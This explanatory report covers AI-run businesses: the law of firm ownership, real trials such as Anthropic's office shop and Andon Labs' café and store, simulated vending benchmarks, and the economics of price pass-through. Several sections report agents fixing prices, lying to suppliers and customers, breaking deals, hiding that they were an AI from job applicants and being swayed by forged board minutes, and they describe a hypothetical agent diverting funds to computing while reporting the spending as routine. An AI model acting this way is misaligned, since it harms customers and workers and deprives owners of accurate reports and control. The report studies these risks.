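# Fully automated firms run by AI agents: prices, ownership, control and the use of revenue

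## What a fully automated firm is

A fully automated firm is a business in which AI agents make the operating and management decisions, even if humans own it or do physical work for it. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as writing to suppliers, placing orders and paying bills. Meir Dan-Cohen, a law professor at the University of California, proposed a "personless corporation" well before language models existed. According to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), he thought it would easily pass a kind of Turing test for companies, because it would reinvest its profits and sponsor friendly politicians and cultural events at the right moments, much as other companies do.

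The consultancy BCG said in an article written after September 2025 that no true "AI-only firm" yet existed. In November 2026, the Irish Times article *No employees and prototypes within days* described a start-up that had a founder but no employees and was testing a drug in animals. People who write about such firms tend to expect cheaper goods from them, a loss of human control over money and decisions, or both.

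### The firm and the people around it

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm as the common party to a group of contracts. A worker in General Motors' Chevrolet division, for example, has a contract with General Motors, not with the division or the supervisor. Similarly, if a woman sets up a company to run a hardware shop, the company signs the lease, employs the staff and owns the stock; she does none of this in her own name. On Hansmann's account, a legal entity has two parts: one or more designated people with authority to make contracts and exercise property rights in its name, and a designated pool of assets that backs those contracts. Automation leaves the pool of assets unchanged but replaces the designated people with software, in practice if not in law.

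The shop's suppliers are its creditors because they deliver on credit. If the company fails owing €60,000 and has €40,000 in stock and cash, the suppliers share the €40,000 and cannot claim the owner's flat. Under this rule, called limited liability, owners can lose what they put into a company but are not normally liable for its debts beyond that. A less familiar rule, which Hansmann calls entity shielding and considers more basic, protects the company's assets from the owner's personal creditors. If she goes bankrupt, her personal lenders can claim those assets only after the shop's suppliers have been paid. The two rules keep the company's assets separate from its owner's.

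Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to take its net earnings. Control rights are the powers to decide what the firm does, to spend its money and to replace whoever manages it. The right to the earnings makes the Lisbon owner the residual claimant. If the shop takes in €500,000 and pays out €470,000 in wages, rent, stock, interest and tax, the remaining €30,000 is hers, to withdraw or to leave in the business as retained earnings. There are good incentive reasons for the same people to hold both rights, but this isn't always the case. In a nonprofit, somebody holds control but nobody may receive the surplus. The economics blog post *the ownership of firms* (2018) points out in its summary of Hansmann's theory that a nonprofit therefore has no owners under this definition.

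The Lisbon owner keeps the power to dismiss her manager and delegates nearly everything else. Economists call her the principal and the manager her agent, who should act on her behalf. Owners pay managers to use their judgment because they cannot write instructions for every contingency in advance. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of a manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price, who misses the saving when the market falls. An order to buy at the lowest price is little better, because the cheapest supplier may deliver poor material or be in trouble with regulators.

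Discretion also costs the owner money. The manager may overpay a cousin's wholesale business, and the owner may pay an accountant to look for such deals. The agency cost is everything the owner loses because the manager's aims differ from hers, including the accountant's fee.

### When the manager is software

The owner could replace the manager with an AI agent. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by whether they act on the text they produce. A generative tool drafts marketing copy when a marketer asks for it, while an agent picks the target customers, writes to them, runs the campaign, studies the results and adjusts the next round, with little human oversight. An AI manager is an agent, or a group of agents, with authority to spend the firm's money and bind it to contracts, so it is an agent in the economist's sense as well as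 the software sense.

Suppose that over a year this AI manager spends more and more of the shop's takings on computing capacity for itself and reports the expense as routine IT. The shop still sells hammers, but the spending serves an aim that the owner neither set nor would approve. Here, "unintended goal" means an aim of this kind. The term describes a pattern of behaviour, whether or not software can want anything. It excludes plain errors, such as misreading an invoice, which cost the owner money without serving any aim. The risk is general, because AI developers still lack a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation Apollo Research observe in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

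### Degrees of automation

Most firms that use AI are far from fully automated. Bohnsack and de Wet describe a path with four stages. In the established business model, people decide and do everything important. In the AI-augmented model, software supports selected functions. The airline Ryanair, for example, adjusts fares by algorithm, but its managers still choose the routes and decide how to respond to a price war. In the human-in-the-loop stage, agents lead day-to-day operations, while people set the objectives and step in selectively. In the autonomous business model, agents run and adapt the operations, and people keep only high-level oversight. Bohnsack and de Wet place Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that sells automated sales outreach, close to this last stage. Its three founders are aiming for $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone.

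Even in the autonomous model, a human at the top sets the goal. A firm in which humans make no decisions goes one step further. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades single agents on a five-level scale from tool to full autonomy, and notes that no agent at the top level is yet in operation.

The scale from augmented to autonomous can obscure an important practical arrangement, in which an AI manages human staff. Skyfall AI, a start-up, plans to buy a company and give an AI real authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Andon Labs has already put AI agents in charge of small businesses. In Helsinki, The Irish Times reports, two founders who had built a pair of automated biotech laboratories told an agent to build another. The agent coordinates a budget of roughly $500,000, procures the instruments and instructs the contractors.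 Humans still do the physical work, but the agent makes most of the spending decisions on that project.

AI companies are the best-documented case of work being automated faster than decisions. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegation of AI research to AI agents into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. They count delegation as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do all three without human involvement. Delegation has gone furthest in doing the work, with agents writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, merges into its codebase. In review, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is something like one in a million of all transcripts. Decision-making is less automated. People still set the broad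 direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, although the share of research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. These figures come from voluntary disclosures, for which each company chooses its own measures, and they describe research departments, which may differ from other businesses such as shops or insurers.

The same report gives a reason why a firm might not stop at partial automation. Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, holds that the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and agents make everything else almost instantaneous, the process can run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. That limit is five times the original speed when *h* is 20%, ten times when it is 10%, and a hundred times when it is 1%. Each human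 step a firm removes therefore raises the limit by more than the one before, which makes the last approvals the most tempting to drop. Anthropic reports that around 80% of its Claude sessions consists of waiting for human input.

### No employees, no managers, no owners

Newspaper accounts of "companies without people" conflate having no employees, no human chief executive and no owners. The drug start-up had no employees, and its agents directed everything from the choice of disease to the trial design, but its founder could overrule them. A company with an AI chief executive may employ hundreds of people. An organization can also have no owners without using AI, as nonprofits show.

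Fagan gives an example of how a firm could lose its managers first and its owners later. A program gathers articles from the web, arranges them into a newsletter, mails it to subscribers and collects the fees through automatic payments. It needs no manager because its decisions are simple enough to fix in advance. If the record of who owns the program disappeared, the newsletter and payments would continue, but nobody could tell whose the payments were or whom to tax. Fagan does not think whole corporations can run on fixed instructions in this way, because circumstances change unforeseeably. An AI manager would handle such changes by using discretion instead of fixed rules.

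| Business | Human employees? | Human managers? | Human owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up whose founder directs AI agents | No | Yes, the founder | Yes |
| Company with an AI manager and human staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| BCG's imagined AI-only insurer | No | No | Yes, its founders |
| Fagan's newsletter after the loss of its records | No | No | Nobody can identify them |
| Nonprofit hospital | Yes | Yes | No |

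The businesses in the second and third rows are fully automated firms as this report defines them, because the definition depends on who makes the decisions. When BCG wrote, though, no jurisdiction recognised an AI as a legal person, so an AI could not formally lead a company, sign binding documents or take on a director's duties. BCG therefore expected human founders to define the mission of any AI-only firm and to sign on its behalf. A bill in Argentina now deals with companies that AI operates.

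### Why such a firm might differ from a human one

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that most of the difference between an automated firm and an ordinary one would come from its workers being digital, rather than from how cheap or clever each one is. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can do, and puts only a 25% probability on his account being roughly right.

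A firm today has to find and train each good engineer. If the engineer is an AI model, the firm can train it once and spread the cost over thousands of copies, which makes it worth giving each copy far deeper expertise than any employee could acquire. The firm can also copy teams that work well together. Patel thinks management changes more than labour. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot oversee some 200,000 employees himself, so he depends on about 30,000 middle managers and on reports that have been filtered several times. Copies of an AI Pichai could fill all the middle-management posts, review every code change and conduct every negotiation.

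The copies would also pool what they learn. Patel imagines a central model, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn through summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It could understand the whole firm, which no human executive can do. Each role would cost as much as the computing it uses, so the firm would spend most on the most valuable decisions. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive. A successful automated firm could also copy itself, including its culture, into a hundred new firms, which a human company cannot do. Markets would then select among these new firms and their successors.

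Patel infers that the principal-agent problem inside the firm disappears, because every worker is a copy of the boss. This depends on the original having the aim its owners set. If the original serves an unintended goal, 30,000 copies serve it too, and there is no dissenting middle manager to notice. Patel acknowledges that the principal-agent problem gets worse between the AI managers, who know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who know roughly nothing. Frictionless sharing between copies is also an assumption about future systems. BCG is just as confident that a chief executive's decision would spread through an AI-only firm with "perfect alignment and zero resistance", but it lists coordination among agents as one of the problems that such firms have yet to solve.

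*Looking back from 2041*, a scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar companies emerging without anyone building a general-purpose artificial executive like mega-Sundar. In the 2020s, workers consult AI more and more, and firms reorganize their workflows around whatever automates well. In the 2030s, firms begin to automate the choice of what to automate. People check this process for errors until the checking can be automated too. The first corporations with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, with human boards doing something close to management. A few years later, many companies have a human board, some human employees for tasks that suit people, and effectively no humans in between. Companies that are slow to automate fail because they cannot compete on price.

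In this scenario, boards outlast managers largely because the law protects board seats. In 2041 all but two small countries still require human directors, but those directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work. A tiny fraction of corporations have no human control even in theory. The scenario is explicitly an exploration, not a forecast. One commenter objected that management is many tasks, and that an AI able to keep a project timeline may be a long way from one able to set strategy, so middle management would thin out unevenly.

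### Cheaper goods, and money in the hands of an agent

BCG asks its readers to imagine an insurer that has no underwriters or claims adjusters, settles claims in minutes and charges premiums 50% lower than its rivals'. The 50% comes from an invented headline and is not an estimate. Such a firm would pay for energy and computing instead of wages, benefits and office leases, and if that costs less, it can charge less. The first claim to examine is therefore that fully automated firms lower the prices people pay for goods and services.

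The other claim is that the same firm puts resources in the hands of an agent with goals of its own. A firm is an unusually convenient holder of resources because it has a separate fund, can make contracts and has recurring income. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an agent in charge of research at an AI company could misuse computing power to improve its own hacking skills and so get round the company's safeguards. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) imagines an automated trading organisation that buys stakes in a dozen firms by noon and trades illegally on what it learns from them. Its human owners are anonymous, so the authorities find no one to hold to account.

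Both claims begin with removing people from production and decision-making. The clerk in the Porto shop earns €20,000 a year. When the owner replaces the clerk with software, the shop saves that wage and may pass part of it on to customers as lower prices. The shop also loses someone who might have asked why it was buying so much computing capacity, refused to sign for it, or telephoned Lisbon.

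## What happened when AI agents were given businesses to run

An AI manager can lower prices or divert money only if it can keep a business running. Since early 2025, Andon Labs has been testing whether AI agents can do this, first with vending machines and later with a shop and a café. It also runs simulated businesses. Its agents have become much better at buying and selling, but they still lose track of orders and buy things nobody can use. In the simulations, several of the newer models have also fixed prices or lied to suppliers.

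### Anthropic's office shop

The first real shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop when Claudius emailed for help. They also posed as its wholesaler without telling it, and none of its emails went to anyone outside the experiment.

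Claudius lost money, mostly by being too obliging. Employees ordered tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost, so it sold many for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius said it would end discount codes but offered them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

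Claudius's oddest failure came at the end of March 2025, when it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this. The company concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the faults.

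The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports the results of those repairs. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering, and it could always see what each item had cost. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

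Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and was meant to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash also made an arithmetic error in a progress report, which listed revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 but understated the remaining gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25.

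Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The copied managers in Patel's imagined firm might share blind spots too.

Giving Claudius a checklist helped more than giving it a boss. Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Anthropic also credits a separate agent that handled custom merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

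Claudius and Cash showed little awareness of the law. Both were ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge. That was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

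By November 2025, Anthropic's employees had months of practice at tricking Claudius and the novelty was wearing off, so the company lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. The columnist Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock. The machine had no sensors or locks, and customers were trusted to pay.

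The first version, again running on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced what was meant to be a one-day free-for-all. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

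The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and put Seymour Cash in charge. It refused to give discounts or grant special requests until Long returned with two forged documents. One described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's staff. The other was a set of minutes in which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit selling. Cash discussed the documents with Claudius and accepted them, and everything was free again.

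Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the context window might have filled up with so many messages that the agents lost track of their instructions. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible, added that this model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that customers use. The trick matters for control as well as competence, because anyone who could convince the agents that the board had made a decision could decide what the firm did.

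### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Vending machines are tiny businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales from seven of them at a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. By the following spring, the company considered them "too easy" for the newest models, according to a launch post quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It moved on to businesses with premises and staff.

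Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a corporate credit card and told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Blooloop reports that Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards. Luna also hired a contractor to build the furniture, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and took on two full-time workers. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did not mention that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring someone.

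Luna prepared the shop for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. A New York Times reporter, quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, found empty front windows, no sign, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The forecast was wrong, and after four months the shop was about $62,000 down. Rent for that period comes to $30,000, so if it was paid from the same account, nearly half of the loss did not depend on Luna's choice of stock. In August the shop dismissed an employee for the first time.

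The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, and staffed by human baristas. Its budget was more than $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that some weeks later the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of that budget left. Much of the spending went on setting up, so the totals do not show whether the café covers its costs in an ordinary week.

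Mona kept buying things that the kitchen could not use. In its first week of ordering stock, it bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to a company post quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that 3,000 nitrile gloves were also delivered.

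Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told a Fortune conference in June 2026, a year after the office vending machine started, that he did not think humans could run one much better than his agents. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes Petersson as saying that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

Before the same conference, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo took requests from about 25 Fortune journalists. It refused to buy firearms, and it refused another improper request even when shown a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. The night before the event it ordered everything at once, and the delivery only just arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent handles a single task well but struggles with a hundred at once.

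### What people still decided

Luna owns nothing in Hansmann's sense, although Petersson describes his companies as having no human decision-makers and an archived copy of the Andon Market website calls Luna the "Owner" of an "AI-owned boutique". Andon Labs put up the money and signed the lease, and it also signed the Stockholm lease. It formally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay so that, in its words, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

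People also made some of the management decisions in these trials. Andon Labs chose to commit to $7,500 a month for three years, a total of $270,000 and nearly three times Luna's whole budget. The company also decided to offer the wage guarantee. Luna does have considerable discretion over daily business. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, the agent claims to set prices, approve orders and draw up staff schedules mostly without human input, and to take strategic uncertainties to "the Board".

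Claudius had less freedom. People checked its purchases and had to intervene when it misread a vote on the new AI chief executive's name and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. None of these businesses was fully automated. People could overrule the agents, made the largest commitments for them, and kept trials going through losses that might have closed an independent shop.

### Simulated businesses

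When a real shop does badly, it is hard to tell whether the agent or the location is to blame, because nobody can rerun the shop with a different manager. Simulations avoid this problem by testing different agents under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs' original test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, researches products and checks its stock and cash, and it passes the physical jobs to a second agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, according to Steel.dev, but every model had runs that failed after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule, and the models rarely recovered from these mistakes.

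The current version gives each model $500 and a simulated year, and scores it on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. One run can take 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,017, according to Inc. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 took first place with $11,181.87, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

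Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark about the office machine. But it assumes a skilled player, and the average snack-machine operator might do much worse.

Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

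Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs had it reason less. According to the company, long reasoning fills the context window, so the system has to compress its history more often and loses details. Claude Fable 5, tested in June, also finished below Opus 4.7, but changing how much it reasoned made little difference.

In the multi-seller version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know their rivals are AIs but see them only under human pseudonyms. In the round of 24 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, though some press coverage gives that figure as a result from this contest.

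All these tests measure whether an agent can manage a business, not whether it can do the work the business sells. The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how many of the results a client would accept. The best agent in the first round succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That result is older than every model in the July 2026 Arena round, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

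### Price-fixing and lies

As the agents got better at making money in the simulation, Andon Labs began to find misconduct. The company, quoted in Inc., said Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In the Arena, the model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

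All of this served the goal Andon Labs had set, which was to finish with as much money as possible, so it is not evidence of an unintended goal. The agents pursued the owner's goal by means most owners would forbid, and an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have been pleased with the results.

Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether somebody might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they broke the agreed price. When it turned down a collusive deal, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons.

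The next model tested, Fable 5, behaved worse still. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This may be partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination. It lied to a supplier, saying that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

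Yet Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids acts that are easy to detect more than acts that are harmful, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one test.

In July 2026 the models also cheated each other. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that each was paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so Sol could expect most of the sales by undercutting the others by one cent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this test, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus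 5 invented rival bids to use in negotiations with suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

| Model | Final balance running alone | Price agreements | Lies on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Organised a cartel | To suppliers, rivals and customers |
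| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Took part, less often than earlier models | Andon Labs found none |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Proposed every cartel in five Arena runs | To a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made agreements and broke 11 | To suppliers |

Models that lied did not always do better. The two highest balances in the table belong to models that lied, but Fable 5 also lied and did poorly. The stronger evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude in those five Arena runs and still finished ahead of both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

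The simulations were run only a few times, and the models often noted in their reasoning that they were in a simulation where no real customer would suffer. The real shops don't show how much this affects prices, because none had a rival AI nearby to collude with. Controlled pricing experiments offer firmer evidence. However, the agent Luna did withhold the truth from real job applicants by staying silent when that helped the business.

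### Why the agents failed

Earlier models seem to have been too generous. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it treat customers as a friend would. Sonnet 3.7 gave away tungsten cubes, Sonnet 4.5 needed a lot of prompting to hold its prices, and by 2026 Opus models were withholding refunds they owed. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed its shop's model, tools and instructions at about the same time, and the later cases come from simulations.

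Manipulation has been harder to fix. Sonnet 4.5 resisted simple haggling but gave in to forged board papers. Vendo's refusals in June 2026 are encouraging, but declining to buy a gun is easier than telling whether a document that changes the owner's instructions is real. Opus 4.8 wired thousands of dollars to fake wholesalers, which its predecessor had mostly avoided, so gullibility varies by model. But any shop manager is exposed to manipulation, because the job requires dealing with strangers, some of whom will lie.

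The causes of the agents' memory loss are disputed. Andon Labs blames full context windows for the collapse at the Wall Street Journal and for Opus 4.8's poor scores. In the original Vending-Bench experiments, however, there was no clear correlation between failures and a full window, and the agents had unlimited external notes. Steel.dev's summary attributes the breakdowns to faulty retrieval and reasoning. The problem persisted across models from different companies, and Vendo's lost orders suggest that it gets worse as an agent handles more jobs at once. A business that takes many orders at once would therefore be harder for an agent to run than one with a single queue, even with the same total sales.

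AI agents still give too little attention to profit, but in different ways than before. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 product. Later models in the simulation rarely miss a chance like that, though Opus 4.8 kept its Coke well above competitors' prices after sales had stopped and called this "premium positioning". Luna's and Mona's losses had more to do with surplus stock and unusable ingredients. Mona had to learn from messages what a human manager would have seen by standing in the café's kitchen, such as the lack of a stove.

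Petersson draws on the same difference for his timetable. He thinks AI could already replace the people who run a vending business, and could replace those at a company like Walmart in about two years and those in health care in about five. He attributes the delay to regulation and physical unpredictability. The eggs and the tinned tomatoes fit that explanation well, but the forged minutes and the $9,000 membership do not, because both reached the agents as ordinary text.

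## How replacing labour with AI changes costs and prices

Andon Labs funded its shop and café, so their prices are a poor guide to what an automated firm would charge if it had to cover its costs from sales. Economic models are more useful here, and they show that customers can receive all or none of the money a firm saves on wages, depending mainly on how much competition the firm and its AI supplier face.

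### From the payroll to the price tag

A hypothetical company spends $10 on each product label it translates, with $6 going to a translator and $4 to everything else. If an AI system does the translator's work for $1, the cost per label falls to $5. The $10 and $5 are marginal costs, meaning the cost of producing one more label.

If many firms sell identical translations and all of them can automate, the price falls from $10 to $5, and customers get the whole saving. Any firm that kept charging $10 would lose its customers to one charging $9, which would lose them to one charging $8, and so on until the price just covered the $5 cost.

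A monopolist passes on less of the cost saving to its customers. Suppose demand is P = 20 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of labels sold per day, in thousands. Before automation, the monopolist maximises its profit by selling 5,000 labels a day at $15, which earns it $25,000 a day. After automation, it sells 7,500 a day at $12.50 and earns $56,250. It doesn't sell more because it would have to lower the price of every label it already sells.

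Most markets lie somewhere between these two cases. In the Cournot model, a standard description of competition among a few sellers, n equal firms each choose how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given. If demand is P = a − Q and each firm has marginal cost c, a firm selling q units earns (a − Q − c)q. It expands until the margin on one more unit, a − Q − c, equals q, which is what it loses on its existing sales as the price drops. Setting Q = nq gives the price:

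P = (a + nc)/(n + 1)

With four firms, the price falls from (20 + 40)/5 = $12 to (20 + 20)/5 = $8. The pass-through, which is the change in price divided by the change in marginal cost, is n/(n + 1) for n firms. It is a half for a monopolist and four fifths for four firms, and it approaches one as n grows.

| Sellers | Price before | Price after | Pass-through | Markup before | Markup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
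| Full competition | $10.00 | $5.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four firms | $12.00 | $8.00 | 80% | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Two firms | $13.33 | $10.00 | 67% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Monopolist | $15.00 | $12.50 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 |

The price falls in every case, but the markup, which is the price divided by marginal cost, rises in every case except full competition. Four firms that used to charge 20% above marginal cost now charge 60% above it, yet their customers pay a third less than before. A rising markup therefore does not prove that automation has made goods more expensive.

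These pass-through rates depend on the straight-line demand curve. If a 1% price rise instead always reduces the monopolist's sales by about 3%, the monopolist always charges one and a half times its cost. Its price then falls from $15 to $7.50, which is a bigger drop than the cost saving. At the old price of $15, customers respond equally strongly under both demand curves, so the firm's sales records from before automation might not show which one it faced. The example also assumes that nobody has to check the AI's translations. Paying people to check them would add some of the $6 back to the cost of a label.

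AI can change prices without replacing any workers. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) models AI as a tool for predicting demand. Firms in the model must hire workers before they know how much customers will want, and a firm with a good forecast hires more for busy days and fewer for slow ones. Output grows with labour raised to a power α. In the short run, the average price falls if α is above one half and rises if α is below one half, because the cuts on slow days then outweigh the expansion on busy ones. If α is between a third and a half, customers gain despite the higher average price, because firms produce more when people want more. In the long run, when firms can also adjust their equipment and premises, AI generally lowers prices. The model predates AI agents that run businesses, but an AI manager also forecasts demand when it orders stock.

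### The AI supplier's share

The label firms paid $1 per label for AI. Suppose the AI also costs $1 per label to supply, and only one company supplies it. That company can earn more by raising its usage fee to $6, the cost of a translator. A label then again costs $10 to produce, and the price with four firms returns to $12. Buyers gain nothing from the automation, even though the translators have lost their jobs. The supplier's most profitable fee would be $8.50 if the firms had no alternative, but above $6 they would go back to human translators.

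Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model this kind of limit in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. Their "adoption frontier" links the usage fees a supplier can charge to what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. They find that a monopolist typically prices on that frontier. In the label example, if translators became willing to work for $4 a label because their other options had worsened, the highest fee the supplier could charge would also fall to $4.

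Usage fees raise the cost of each unit a firm produces. A supplier can also charge a fixed fee for access to the AI. This access fee doesn't change marginal cost, but Athey and Scott Morton find that it limits how many firms enter the market and how much variety they offer. They also find that if a government caps one fee, the supplier collects more through the other.

This can happen in the label market, for example. Suppose a regulator caps the usage fee at $1. If one firm already uses AI, a second firm that adopts it raises its profit from $1,000 to $25,000 a day, so it will pay an access fee of up to $24,000. A third firm would gain only about $14,000. The supplier earns most by charging just under $24,000, which two of the four firms will pay. The other two cannot match the costs of the firms using AI, so they sell nothing. The price settles at $10 instead of the $8 it would have been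 if all four had used the AI. The supplier collects almost $48,000 a day, more than the $40,000 it would have made from the $6 usage fee.

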